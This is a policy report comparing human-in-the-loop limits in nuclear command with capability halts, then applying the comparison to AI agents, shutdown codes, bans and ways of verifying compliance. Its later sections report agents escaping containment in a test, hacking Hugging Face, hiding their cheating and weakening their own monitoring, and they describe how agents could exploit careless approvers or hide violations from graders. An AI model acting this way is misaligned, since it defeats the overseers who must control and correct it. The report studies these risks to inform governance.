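| People decide on nuclear launch | 50 years or more since a machine could have done it | All nuclear states, as far as anyone knows | It survived the Cold War | Little, for countries with missile submarines |
| Patriot crews avoid automatic mode | 1984 to 1991 | The US Army | Crews dropped it in their first war against ballistic missiles | Potentially a city or a base |
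| People approve reactor restarts | Decades | American power companies | Little rivalry | Some lost electricity sales |
| Recombinant DNA halt | About seven months | Apparently every laboratory | Only scientific competition | A short delay |
| Biological weapons ban | Since 1975 | Most members, but not the Soviet Union | A superpower cheated | Little, for countries that saw no use for the weapons |
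| Nuclear test halt | 30 years or more | The five major powers, unless the accusations are true | Strained but holding | Least for countries with the most test data |

### The case for autonomy limits

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. The two superpowers, each afraid of falling behind the other, had spent four decades building more accurate missiles, quieter submarines and faster warning systems. Yet no state is known to have handed the launch decision to a machine.

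Governments automated much of the work before and after the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but left the decision itself to people. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes an American system, introduced in 1968, that could keep transmitting a launch order after an attack had destroyed the command centers, but a person had to start it. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other, but computers could reportedly restore the old targets in ten seconds.

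The limit on automation has also lasted longer than the treaties that capped arsenals. New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, has expired, and Kristensen and colleagues find that the number of usable warheads worldwide is growing again.

A limit on autonomy is probably easier to sustain between rivals than a halt on capability, because it doesn't freeze any country's position. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control but let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of research on nuclear history, cites an argument that rivals will never see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. The test ban has a similar problem, since it favors countries that already have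 data from hundreds of explosions. A rule that people must decide on launches doesn't put any country at a similar disadvantage, because each can keep improving its missiles.

The launch limit lasted through an arms race that peaked at 70,300 warheads, which was a hard test. The buildup doesn't show that capability halts fail, because for most of it no treaty forbade it. The world's arsenals have also since shrunk to about 12,200 warheads, 83 percent below the peak, with most of the reduction in the 1990s.

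Limits on automation and halts on capability also differ less in duration than they seem to. Truman reserved the decision to use the bomb for himself in 1945, but no machine could have made that decision then. If the limit on automating launch is dated from the early 1970s, it is about as old as the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Restraint that protected the leader

The strongest objection to this case is that leaders gave up almost nothing. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, observes that practically every nuclear-armed state appears to leave the launch decision to a single leader. American officials originally saw that arrangement as a safeguard against generals, and he thinks it probably worked that way into the 1960s, when presidents several times resisted more warlike military advice. But a leader who refuses to let a machine launch also keeps a great deal of personal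 power. If that was the motive, we can learn little from the record about rules that would take something away from the people who must accept them.

Predelegation is a partial answer, because presidents did delegate some of their authority to launch nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that up to seven senior commanders held this authority at times between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. One risk was that a commander might interpret his instructions broadly. General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground.

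Feaver and Geers add a third aim, firm civilian control, to the always/never dilemma. Predelegation, which gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, served "always" at the expense of "never" and civilian control. To order a response after an attack on Washington, a commander had to hold everything needed to issue a valid order, so subordinates could not tell an unauthorized order from a genuine one.

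Presidents gave generals advance authority to use nuclear weapons, a practice called predelegation. They could choose and instruct these generals, and overrule them once communications returned. Their reliance on generals is weak evidence that they were reluctant to trust machines, because Eisenhower had no suitable machine to reject. By the time one was feasible, the US government was moving away from predelegation, and it reportedly planned to revoke some or all of it in 1976.

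A leader's self-interest also protects only the leader's own decision from automation. Replacing the president with a computer would take away his power, but replacing the launch crews would increase it, because crews can refuse orders. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that an authoritarian government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that only a few trusted officials were involved. He names China, North Korea and Pakistan as examples, though he has no evidence that any of them has done this. Perimeter reduced the number of people involved by bypassing the officers at intermediate command posts.

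Some countries would also give up more than others by limiting automation. Horowitz and colleagues expect a country to take more risks with automation if it doubts that its weapons or its command system would survive a first strike. They write that Chinese officials worry more about a warning system missing an attack than about a false alarm. Fear of a missed attack is the fear most likely to make a fast machine attractive.

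Some evidence of that attraction comes from Jacquelyn Schneider's war games. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, published by Reader Supported News, reports that in many of the games, players who feared a complete breakdown of command wanted an algorithm to decide on a nuclear counterstrike by itself. The games are short and stressful, and the players seldom worked out how such a system would operate. They also had no real power to lose by handing over the decision. Still, if people drop the limit this readily when their own power isn't at stake, self-interest may explain much of why people kept it in the real cases.

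### Few refusals, and fewer witnesses

A government's refusal of a machine is better evidence of restraint if the machine worked and people wanted it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses an even stricter test. It collects cases in which someone expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would not fall directly on them.

The limit on automating nuclear launch fails that test, because a leader who started a nuclear war by mistake would probably be among the dead. It nearly fails the easier test too, because the only detailed design that a government appears to have rejected is Viktor Surikov's trigger for Soviet missiles, and there is no evidence that it worked. Anthropic's refusal to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons comes closer to passing the strict test, since the company lost government business by refusing and the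 weapons would mostly have endangered other people. But Anthropic also said that the technology was unreliable, so it may not have seen much to gain from supplying it.

Because of secrecy, the record on keeping humans in nuclear launch decisions may be worse than it looks. The Soviet germ program employed thousands of scientists and killed people downwind of a factory, yet foreign governments could not prove for years that it existed. An automatic launch system would need far fewer staff and would do nothing visible before a war. President Johnson changed the Furtherance orders in 1968, but the public learned of them only after the government began releasing papers on predelegation in 1998. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists the use of AI in nuclear command as an area of growing uncertainty. The claim that no state is known to have automated its launch decision is well supported,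 but the stronger claim that no state has done so rests partly on trust.

An honest account of who has the authority to use nuclear weapons can still mislead, because others may be physically able to use them. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), political scientist Vipin Narang argues that every nuclear state at some point passes on the physical ability to use its weapons, whoever holds the formal right. American submarine crews had that ability until 1997.

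Limits on automation are easiest to observe outside nuclear command, and several of those limits did not last. Patriot crews, like naval crews before them, stopped approving each shot when they had only seconds to decide. Shorter warning times could put similar pressure on a nuclear launch decision, although a mistaken launch would be far worse than a mistaken shot at a missile.

A limit can also stay in force while the human decision becomes a formality, as it did for the crew that approved the shot at the Tornado. The Soviet Union had a similar problem at the strategic level. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a KGB computer program that compared Soviet and American strength and was meant to determine when Soviet leaders needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to feed it data that matched what their leaders already feared, and its results reinforced the fear. Many of those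 leaders had trained as engineers and may have found a numerical answer especially convincing. During a NATO exercise in 1983, Moscow allegedly put some forces on higher alert because it thought the exercise might be the start of an attack. People would still have decided whether to launch, but partly on the basis of results that reflected their existing suspicions.

Adding a human reviewer may not help much. Johnson warns of "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort when someone else is doing the same job. He thinks it also affects people who share the job with a computer.

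### Maas and Grace on technologies that nobody built

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and technology, disputes the assumption behind the argument for autonomy limits that halts on capability are rare and fragile. By his count, governments pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. The bomb Edward Teller envisioned, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or abandonment, though he says many need much more study.

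He thinks people overlook these cases because weapons that were never built get little attention. Historians who notice an abandoned project may assume that it could never have worked, and miss that someone chose to stop it for other reasons. Successful halts on capability are therefore easy to undercount. Secrecy around nuclear command has the opposite effect, making limits on autonomy look stronger than they are because governments hide breaches.

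In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes the broader claim that "restraint is not radical". Her examples include technologies with large economic value. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued genetic modification of humans, although it might make them more competitive and no agreement among them forbids it. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

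She also objects to the habit of dismissing temporary halts as worthless. Her objection is a fair criticism of judging rules by how long they last. The recombinant DNA halt ended after seven months because scientists had used the time to write safety rules. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted half a century but failed to stop the largest biological weapons program.

Many of the examples are weaker evidence of restraint than they first appear. Maas accepts that cost, doubts about feasibility and political infighting ended many of the projects, and that worries about risk, treaties or public opinion seem to have been decisive in only a few. Some of his explanations are debatable. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that gasoline cars were more masculine, but poor batteries probably mattered more. Grace allows that some of the weapons on her list may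 not be useful. A government does not show restraint when it drops a useless weapon or declines a launch computer it did not want.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) offers contrary evidence from the Industrial Revolution, when England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers but its technology spread abroad anyway. The paper finds no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay inventions with such large economic benefits. But England was trying to keep its advantage and continued to use the machines. Its failure shows how hard it is to deny rivals a profitable technology, which is a different task from persuading everyone, including one's own country, to give it up.

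### How the choice of cases changes the answer

The eight cases all come from fields where people argued about whether humans should keep making a decision. When telephone companies replaced the operators who connected calls, hardly anyone proposed keeping them as a safeguard. If the cases included many fields like this, withheld automation would look rare. The eight cases can therefore show what tends to happen after people try to withhold automation, but not how often they withhold it.

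The three halts are not a representative sample either. The Biological Weapons Convention is famous partly because the Soviet Union violated it so badly. If the examples were radiological weapons and human genetic modification instead of germ weapons and recombinant DNA, the halts would look broad, durable and not very burdensome. Limits on autonomy would seem to last only until the first serious war if the example were the Patriot missile system instead of nuclear launch.

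The general claim that autonomy limits are firmer than capability halts depends heavily on which examples one picks, especially on how much weight one gives to nuclear launch. It is safer to claim only that the launch limit has survived a more dangerous rivalry than any of the three halts, except perhaps the one on nuclear testing, without requiring either side to accept weaker forces.

The choice of cases has less effect on the conclusion that a rule's survival depends on how much people must give up. Limits on automation and halts on capability both lasted when the people bound by them thought they were giving up little. The United States dropped germ weapons that it considered nearly useless, and it kept a president in charge of missiles that submarines could back up. They failed when somebody saw a large advantage in breaking them, as Soviet officials did with germ weapons and the US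 Army did with Patriot's automatic mode.

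## Limits on autonomy for advanced AI

Companies sell AI agents for the work they do without supervision, so a rule that makes them wait for a person makes them less useful every day. Leaders gave up very little under the rule on nuclear launch. Several researchers and one large company nevertheless proposed autonomy limits for AI in 2025 and 2026, while others think such limits would fail and want to halt the development of more capable systems.

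### How much an agent may do alone

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a firm upper limit on autonomy. It ranks agents by how much of a program's behavior the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. Higher up, the model chooses which branch of the program to follow, then which tools to use, then whether to keep going. At the top, the model writes new code and runs it.

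Mitchell and colleagues object to the highest of five levels of AI agent autonomy because developers lose control there. At the four lower levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can cause breaches that nobody foresaw. The researchers considered 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and safety, and concluded that risks to people grow as people hand over control. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy. They drew on research papers, marketing and industry surveys, and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

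The proposed limit is not easy to apply because the proposal's table is broader than its text. The table puts any agent that writes and runs code at the top level, which would include ordinary coding agents. The text refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent confined to a sealed test computer might be acceptable.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite the American false alarm of 1980 as a case where people caught a computer's error, but a machine that checked the sensors directly would probably have caught it too.

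Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a developer's choice and offer a scale instead of a single limit, with five levels that describe the user's role. The table applies these levels to one of their examples, in which a user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarizes reports on request | Plans and directs the work |
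| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does part of the work | Edits the plan and can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking about preferences | Gives feedback and can pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only if it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential | Approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

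A level 5 user is on the loop as long as the off-switch works. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of agents that organizations build for themselves, adopts these levels but describes a level 5 user as able only to monitor, and without the off-switch that user would be out of the loop.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which each agent may operate. A certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and surroundings, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them. They also warn against relying too much on the difference between levels 4 and 5. In a safety test of whether an agent can earn money by itself, a level 4 agent might fail only because it has to stop for approval. If users will approve with one click, that agent is about as risky as one that passes.

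### Capable systems that do not act

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality (being able to handle many kinds of task) and intelligence (being good at them). His essay site, Keep the Future Human, argues that nobody should build systems with high levels of all three until developers can guarantee that such systems are secure. Until then, people could use "Tool AI", which does not combine all three.

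A developer could comply with Aguirre's rule by giving up autonomy, generality or high intelligence, so the rule is partly a limit on autonomy and partly a halt on capability. The choice matters because a program that only predicts protein shapes would need extensive retraining before it could run a business, whereas a general and highly intelligent model that lacks only autonomy would need much less work.

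In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" designed to explain observations and answer questions, with estimates of its uncertainty, but not to pursue goals in the world. People could use it to speed up research, check the actions of less trustworthy agents, and help build superintelligent AI (AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks) more safely.

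Bengio's group worries that such a system could develop goals that nobody intended. One precaution is to train the system toward an objective that does not depend on its interactions with the real world. Another is to ask it only about hypothetical situations in which its answer has no effect, so that it has no reason to slant the answer to influence people. If these precautions worked, they would be safer than an approval rule, which leaves any harmful goals in place and relies on a person to catch the results. Nobody has shown that they work on a system more capable than people.

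### Microsoft's draft code

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. Under the code, models must never resist correction or shutdown, and they must communicate in ways people can understand (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). Any violation counts as a failure. Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks and plans to train its models on the final version. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft will guide development from 2027.

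The code limits what models do but not how capable they become. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) notes the code's prediction that superintelligent systems will surpass people at most tasks in the next decade. Microsoft hopes to build some of these systems. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes very advanced systems that would work mostly in particular fields, without "high degrees of autonomy", much as Aguirre recommends.

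Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. A month later Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, went further and promised to stop developing any system that might "run away from us", according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). Microsoft would decide for itself when to apply this capability halt.

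Counting every violation as a failure is a sensible response to models that break rules to finish a task, but it works less well when violations are harder to detect. During training, a model would gain nothing from a forbidden shortcut that graders noticed. If they missed it, training would reward the model for a violation it had managed to hide.

The draft also says that Microsoft's AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might have rights. Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models says the company is "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude can have moral status. The disagreement could matter for shutdown rules, because a company that thought its models might have interests would have a reason to hesitate before switching them off.

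### Demands to halt capability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think it is hopeless to try to control a superintelligence with rules of this kind. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that a modern AI is trained rather than written line by line, so it may end up with goals that its developers did not choose and cannot see. A superintelligence with such goals would have a reason to get rid of people, because they could interfere. On this view, requiring the system to ask permission would not help for long, because it could deceive whoever gives permission. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

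Much depends on whether people can learn from smaller failures first. Aviation engineers improved TCAS by studying incidents, most of which hurt nobody. Developers can study weaker AI systems in the same way, and supporters of autonomy limits expect the lessons to carry over to stronger ones. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a system able to defeat everyone will differ from weaker ones in ways that matter, and that nobody will get a second try.

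In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a forthcoming bill with a similar aim, which has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

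These definitions depend on what a system can do, so a company could not comply by making its system ask permission. They are also very broad. A model that only "matches" people at many tasks might already be on sale, and the magazine Reason complained in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the bill's level of support was unclear when the sponsors announced it.

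The sponsors' two descriptions of the bill differ on systems that can subvert shutdown commands. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists them among the systems the bill would ban. In the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability, so a company could presumably keep the model once it had fixed the problem.

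Sanders's office presents the bill as holding companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI have said they would stop development, and Anthropic has said it would pause, if their systems advanced beyond what their safeguards could handle. As with Suleyman's promise, each company would have to impose the halt on itself while its competitors continued.

### A ban on AI that builds better AI

Casar also wants something narrower, a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In November, according to Reason, he called this ban a priority for the next Congress. It would fall between the two kinds of rule because it would restrict one use of AI, as an autonomy limit does, but in order to slow the growth of capability. Companies could still improve their models by having people do the research.

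A limit on automated research would probably be harder to sustain than the limit on nuclear launch, which let each country keep improving its missiles. A country that gave up automated research could fall behind one that did not.

Congress would also have to decide what counts as building. Suppose a model suggests a faster way to train its successor, and an engineer tests and adopts it. A person made the decision, but the AI came up with the method. A strict ban might rule out one of the main uses of Bengio's Scientist AI, which is to help people build smarter systems safely.

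### Why an agent is harder to limit than a missile

A Minuteman missile can do only what its designers built it to do. To let a computer launch it, engineers would have to connect the two and supply the codes. Turning a capable language model into an agent takes much less work. Mitchell and colleagues sketch a multi-step agent in two lines of code. The program keeps carrying out steps for as long as the model's output calls for another. A programmer can add this basic loop without retraining the model, although a real product also needs tools, passwords and a lot of testing, and models trained to act as agents perform better.

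Any proposal that removes only the autonomy of a general, highly intelligent model has a serious problem, because users could restore that autonomy. Someone could repeatedly ask even a Scientist AI which action would most likely achieve a goal, and have a program carry out each answer. A company could look for such use and block it if the model ran on the company's own servers, but not if it had published the model for anyone to download.

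Agents can also get past limits that their developers intended to keep. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, agents at OpenAI escaped containment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Axios reports that they were looking for answers to an assignment, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. Axios puts the number of agents at over a thousand, while BNN Bloomberg gives roughly 700 for the hack. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, too long for any human supervisor to stop it. AI agents have also weakened their own monitoring.

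Commercial pressure also works against the limits, because agents are already a main product. On the page for Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, Microsoft advertises an agentic coding model built into its programming tools. Customers who buy an agent to save time lose some of that time whenever it stops to ask, so they may prefer a competitor's agent that asks less often.

AI agents also differ from nuclear launch in the number of decisions to review. A country can protect the single decision to launch with codes, keys and trained officers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents take a million actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each. The company would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. If the agents asked about only one action in 1,000, a single reviewer could nearly keep up, but software would have to select the right actions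 for review. If ten of the million were dangerous and the software flagged nine, one dangerous action would go ahead without review every day.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have trouble recognizing which actions are consequential. They also worry that bored users will approve requests without reading them, and that an agent whose aims conflict with the user's could exploit this to get approval for riskier and riskier actions.

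### A short list of reserved actions

One reply is that most of the million actions don't need a person. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that society needs a short, simple list of things AI must never do, even before anyone has worked out a full code. Anthropic already uses a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behavior and relies on Claude's judgment for most other things. It says that firm rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. That risk is a good reason to have only a few firm rules.

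Anthropic's constraints forbid certain actions altogether. Under withheld automation, an agent could instead prepare an action, but a person would have to authorize it. This requirement might apply to large bank transfers, orders for synthetic DNA, the deletion of a hospital's backups, and any change to the software that monitors the agent.

Such a list would be much stronger if somebody other than the agent enforced it. Nuclear weapons designers kept the unlocking codes away from crews rather than relying on them to remember that they needed permission. A bank could similarly refuse any transfer above a certain size until a person confirmed it through a separate channel. This check would apply whether or not the agent considered the transfer important, even if a stranger had built the agent from a downloaded model the day before. But it would protect only systems whose owners had installed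 it, and an agent good at hacking might get around it.

Rules for stopping an agent are even less burdensome. A company could let any employee or monitoring program stop an agent at once, and allow only a person to restart it. As with a reactor trip, stopping on weak evidence makes sense if a false alarm does little harm. A false alarm can do more harm when, for example, an agent is halfway through moving a company's records to a new system, so developers would need to plan safe stopping points.

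Humans must also be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. Training on a code like Microsoft's may teach a model to accept shutdown in most cases, but cutting off its computing power works regardless of what it has learned, provided no copy is running elsewhere.

### When capability itself is the danger

An autonomy limit offers no protection against a user who wants to do harm. Sanders's office says that people have used AI to create new viruses, and it warns that the same ability could produce bioweapons that kill tens of millions. If a model tells someone how to make a dangerous virus, a human is in the loop throughout, because that person asks the question, reads the answer and does the laboratory work.

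Bad advice raises a similar difficulty. The chatbot that misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship in 2026 had no power to send anyone to board it. A far more capable system could have much more influence just by answering questions, especially if it was nearly always right and its users had stopped checking. Those users would still formally make every decision, as the Patriot crew did when it fired on the Tornado, but they would be relying on the system's judgment.

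Limits on autonomy are also hard to apply during testing. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test exercise, so a rule about what finished products may do would not have applied to them. Developers have to let a system act to find out how it behaves, and a sufficiently capable system may be dangerous at that stage. Aguirre's rule and the Sanders–Casar bill address this because they restrict what companies build as well as what they release.

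A halt that everyone obeyed would deal with all three problems, since nobody would have the dangerous system. It would also delay any good the system could do in medicine or science. Removing only particular abilities, which the bill's new agency would supervise, would sacrifice less of that good. But the same knowledge often serves both helpful and harmful purposes. For example, a model that can find software flaws to repair them can also find them for an attacker.

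## How each kind of limit could be checked

Rival governments could more easily check a limit on training AI than a promise to keep people in charge of a launch. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, whereas replacing an officer with a program may take only a software change. But this advantage shrinks every year as developers learn to train capable models with less computation.

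### What satellites cannot see

Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction and observe missile tests, so the two superpowers could count most of the weapons their treaties limited. AI development happens indoors, where satellites can't observe it. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, adds that even an inspector inside the building would learn little without reading the code that was actually running, and that an adversary could disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

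A weapon can look the same whether or not a person makes the decision. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that a military could make a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous by flipping a software switch. Altmann (2024) warns in *Verification Is Possible* that even if inspectors read the whole program and found nothing wrong, the owner could load a different version after they left. A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and the mounting points under the wings. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban, since about 40 countries already own armed drones.

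Inspections also expose secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes this as a general problem of arms control, because the access that reassures a rival can also show it where to attack. The problem is especially severe in nuclear command, because an inspector who traced the path of an order from the president to a silo would know which links to cut. Soviet leaders may have kept Perimeter secret for a similar reason.

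### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking, after an attack, whether a person ordered it. For every attack by a remotely operated weapon, the military would record the operator's screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who the operator and the responsible commander were.

The military would keep this record to itself, but a device at the console would compute a hash of it. A hash is a short code that changes if even one bit of the record changes, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public. It would store the hash with the time of the command. A second glass box, on the weapon, would record when the weapon fired and receive the hash from the console over the radio link.

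Inspectors from a treaty organization would collect the codes on regular visits. Months later, when the details no longer mattered to the fighting, they could ask for the original record of an attack and calculate its hash again. If the hash matched the code they had collected, nobody had altered the record. The time recorded at the console would also have to be earlier than the time recorded on the weapon, or the operator's command could not have caused the shot. Altmann suggests checking some attacks at random and others because they look suspicious, such as one by a swarm that split into more groups than the available operators could have controlled.

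This scheme could expose an attack that no person ordered, and any later attempt to fabricate an order. It might also expose hurried approvals, because the video would show an operator accepting target after target without pausing.

However, a hash cannot show that the original record was honest. A military could have someone press a button for every target the software chose, or leave some weapons off the register. It could also follow the rule in small wars while keeping an autonomous mode ready for a large one, and no record would reveal that mode before its first use. Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating systematically, and he does not know whether governments would hand over their records.

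*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes a test for any such scheme from the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, which is whether a government could detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Sealed records might pass this test for drones, because a war involves many attacks and other governments could respond to the early ones. They would fail it for nuclear launch, because checking the records after a machine had started a nuclear war would be too late. Nuclear states could seal records of exercises and false alarms instead, to show later that people had assessed each warning. But if they opened those records, a rival would learn how well their warning systems worked.

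### Command posts, incidents and fail-safe reviews

Mittelsteadt suggests a way to inspect a weapon without seeing all of it. Inspectors would examine only the part that must stay under human control, such as the firing mechanism, and trace where its instructions come from. The owner could keep everything else closed, but inspectors would assume it contained AI. If the firing mechanism could receive an instruction from a closed part, the weapon would fail.

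Under this method, inspectors at a missile field would visit the crews, watch them turn their keys in a drill, and check that no other connection led to the missiles. They could discover an unstaffed post or a crude bypass. To catch later changes, they could record a hash of the approved software and compare it with a hash of the installed software on the next visit. Mittelsteadt also describes sensors that would pick up the faint electromagnetic radiation a computer gives off as it runs and raise an alarm if the pattern changed.

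A government could defeat such an inspection with a system like Perimeter, whose command rockets could bypass the crews that an inspector would have found on duty. Inspectors would also have trouble tracing an order to its source, because a launch crew sees a coded message and cannot tell whether a president or a computer chose to send it. To find out, inspectors would need access to the national command center, which no government is likely to grant.

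Gubrud and Altmann are more hopeful about detecting a weapon during development. They expect that a powerful autonomous weapon would need large-scale tests, which a government would struggle to hide. This is reasonable for a swarm of drones but not for a launch computer, which its builders could test indoors with simulated data.

Governments could also agree to report incidents to each other. Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for accidents involving military AI, and rules of conduct modeled on a 1972 US-Soviet agreement that set procedures for encounters between the two countries' ships and aircraft at sea. Reports would reveal failures, including some in which a machine had acted without permission. A government could evade this check by staying silent or by blaming a person for what its software did. Even an honest exchange might not settle much. When Brezhnev complained about the false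 alarm of November 1979, Washington rejected his complaint.

A national fail-safe review avoids most of the secrecy problem, because a government examines its own forces. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, describes these reviews as regular, independent and meant to minimize the chance of accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States conducted one in 2022, according to Su and colleagues.

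The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to conduct reviews that account for AI. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment mostly behaved as designed, that engineers could test it adequately, and that human judgment was central. AI puts all three assumptions in doubt. A good review might find that officers had come to depend on a program meant only to assist them. But outsiders would not know whether the reviewers had been free to look everywhere, or whether anyone had acted on their findings. The reviewers might also miss things, since few people understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations.

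These reviews are probably the most useful of the four methods for nuclear weapons, though they do little to reassure a rival. A government can use one to find out whether it is accidentally breaking its own rule, which may be more likely than deliberate cheating.

### Checking a limit on training

Proposals to limit AI capability usually cap the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four specify a cap, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range. Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centers were obeying the cap and that nobody had hidden others.

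A chip registry would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center. This is feasible because few companies can make the chips. Only three firms produce the fast memory they need, and a single company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. A registry would reveal new chips that went missing, but smugglers could get around it, and it would not cover chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

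Satellites and electricity records could help find hidden data centers, though smaller sites leave weaker signs, as the next table shows. Size is given as the number of H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. The last column is based on an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each chip.

| Chips | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to complete 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
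| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hotel or hospital | About 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | About 8 years |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Electricity records can also miss data centers, because smelters and paper mills draw a similarly steady load day and night, and a site with 100 chips uses no more power than millions of ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail before the other checks did. They do not rule out that a government could actively conceal even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

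Inside a known data center, inspectors could do much more. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check what chips are doing:

- security features in the chips that log their activity
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programs for whistleblowers
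- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Inspectors could ask a company to declare its training runs, repeat a small part of one on a computer that both sides trusted, and check whether the result matched. They could then compare the declared work with the total power used. If the chips had done more work than declared, the inspectors would ask what the rest was for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method similar to the glass box, in which inspectors would hash and time-stamp all data entering and leaving a data center and later have the operator show that its declared work matched those records.

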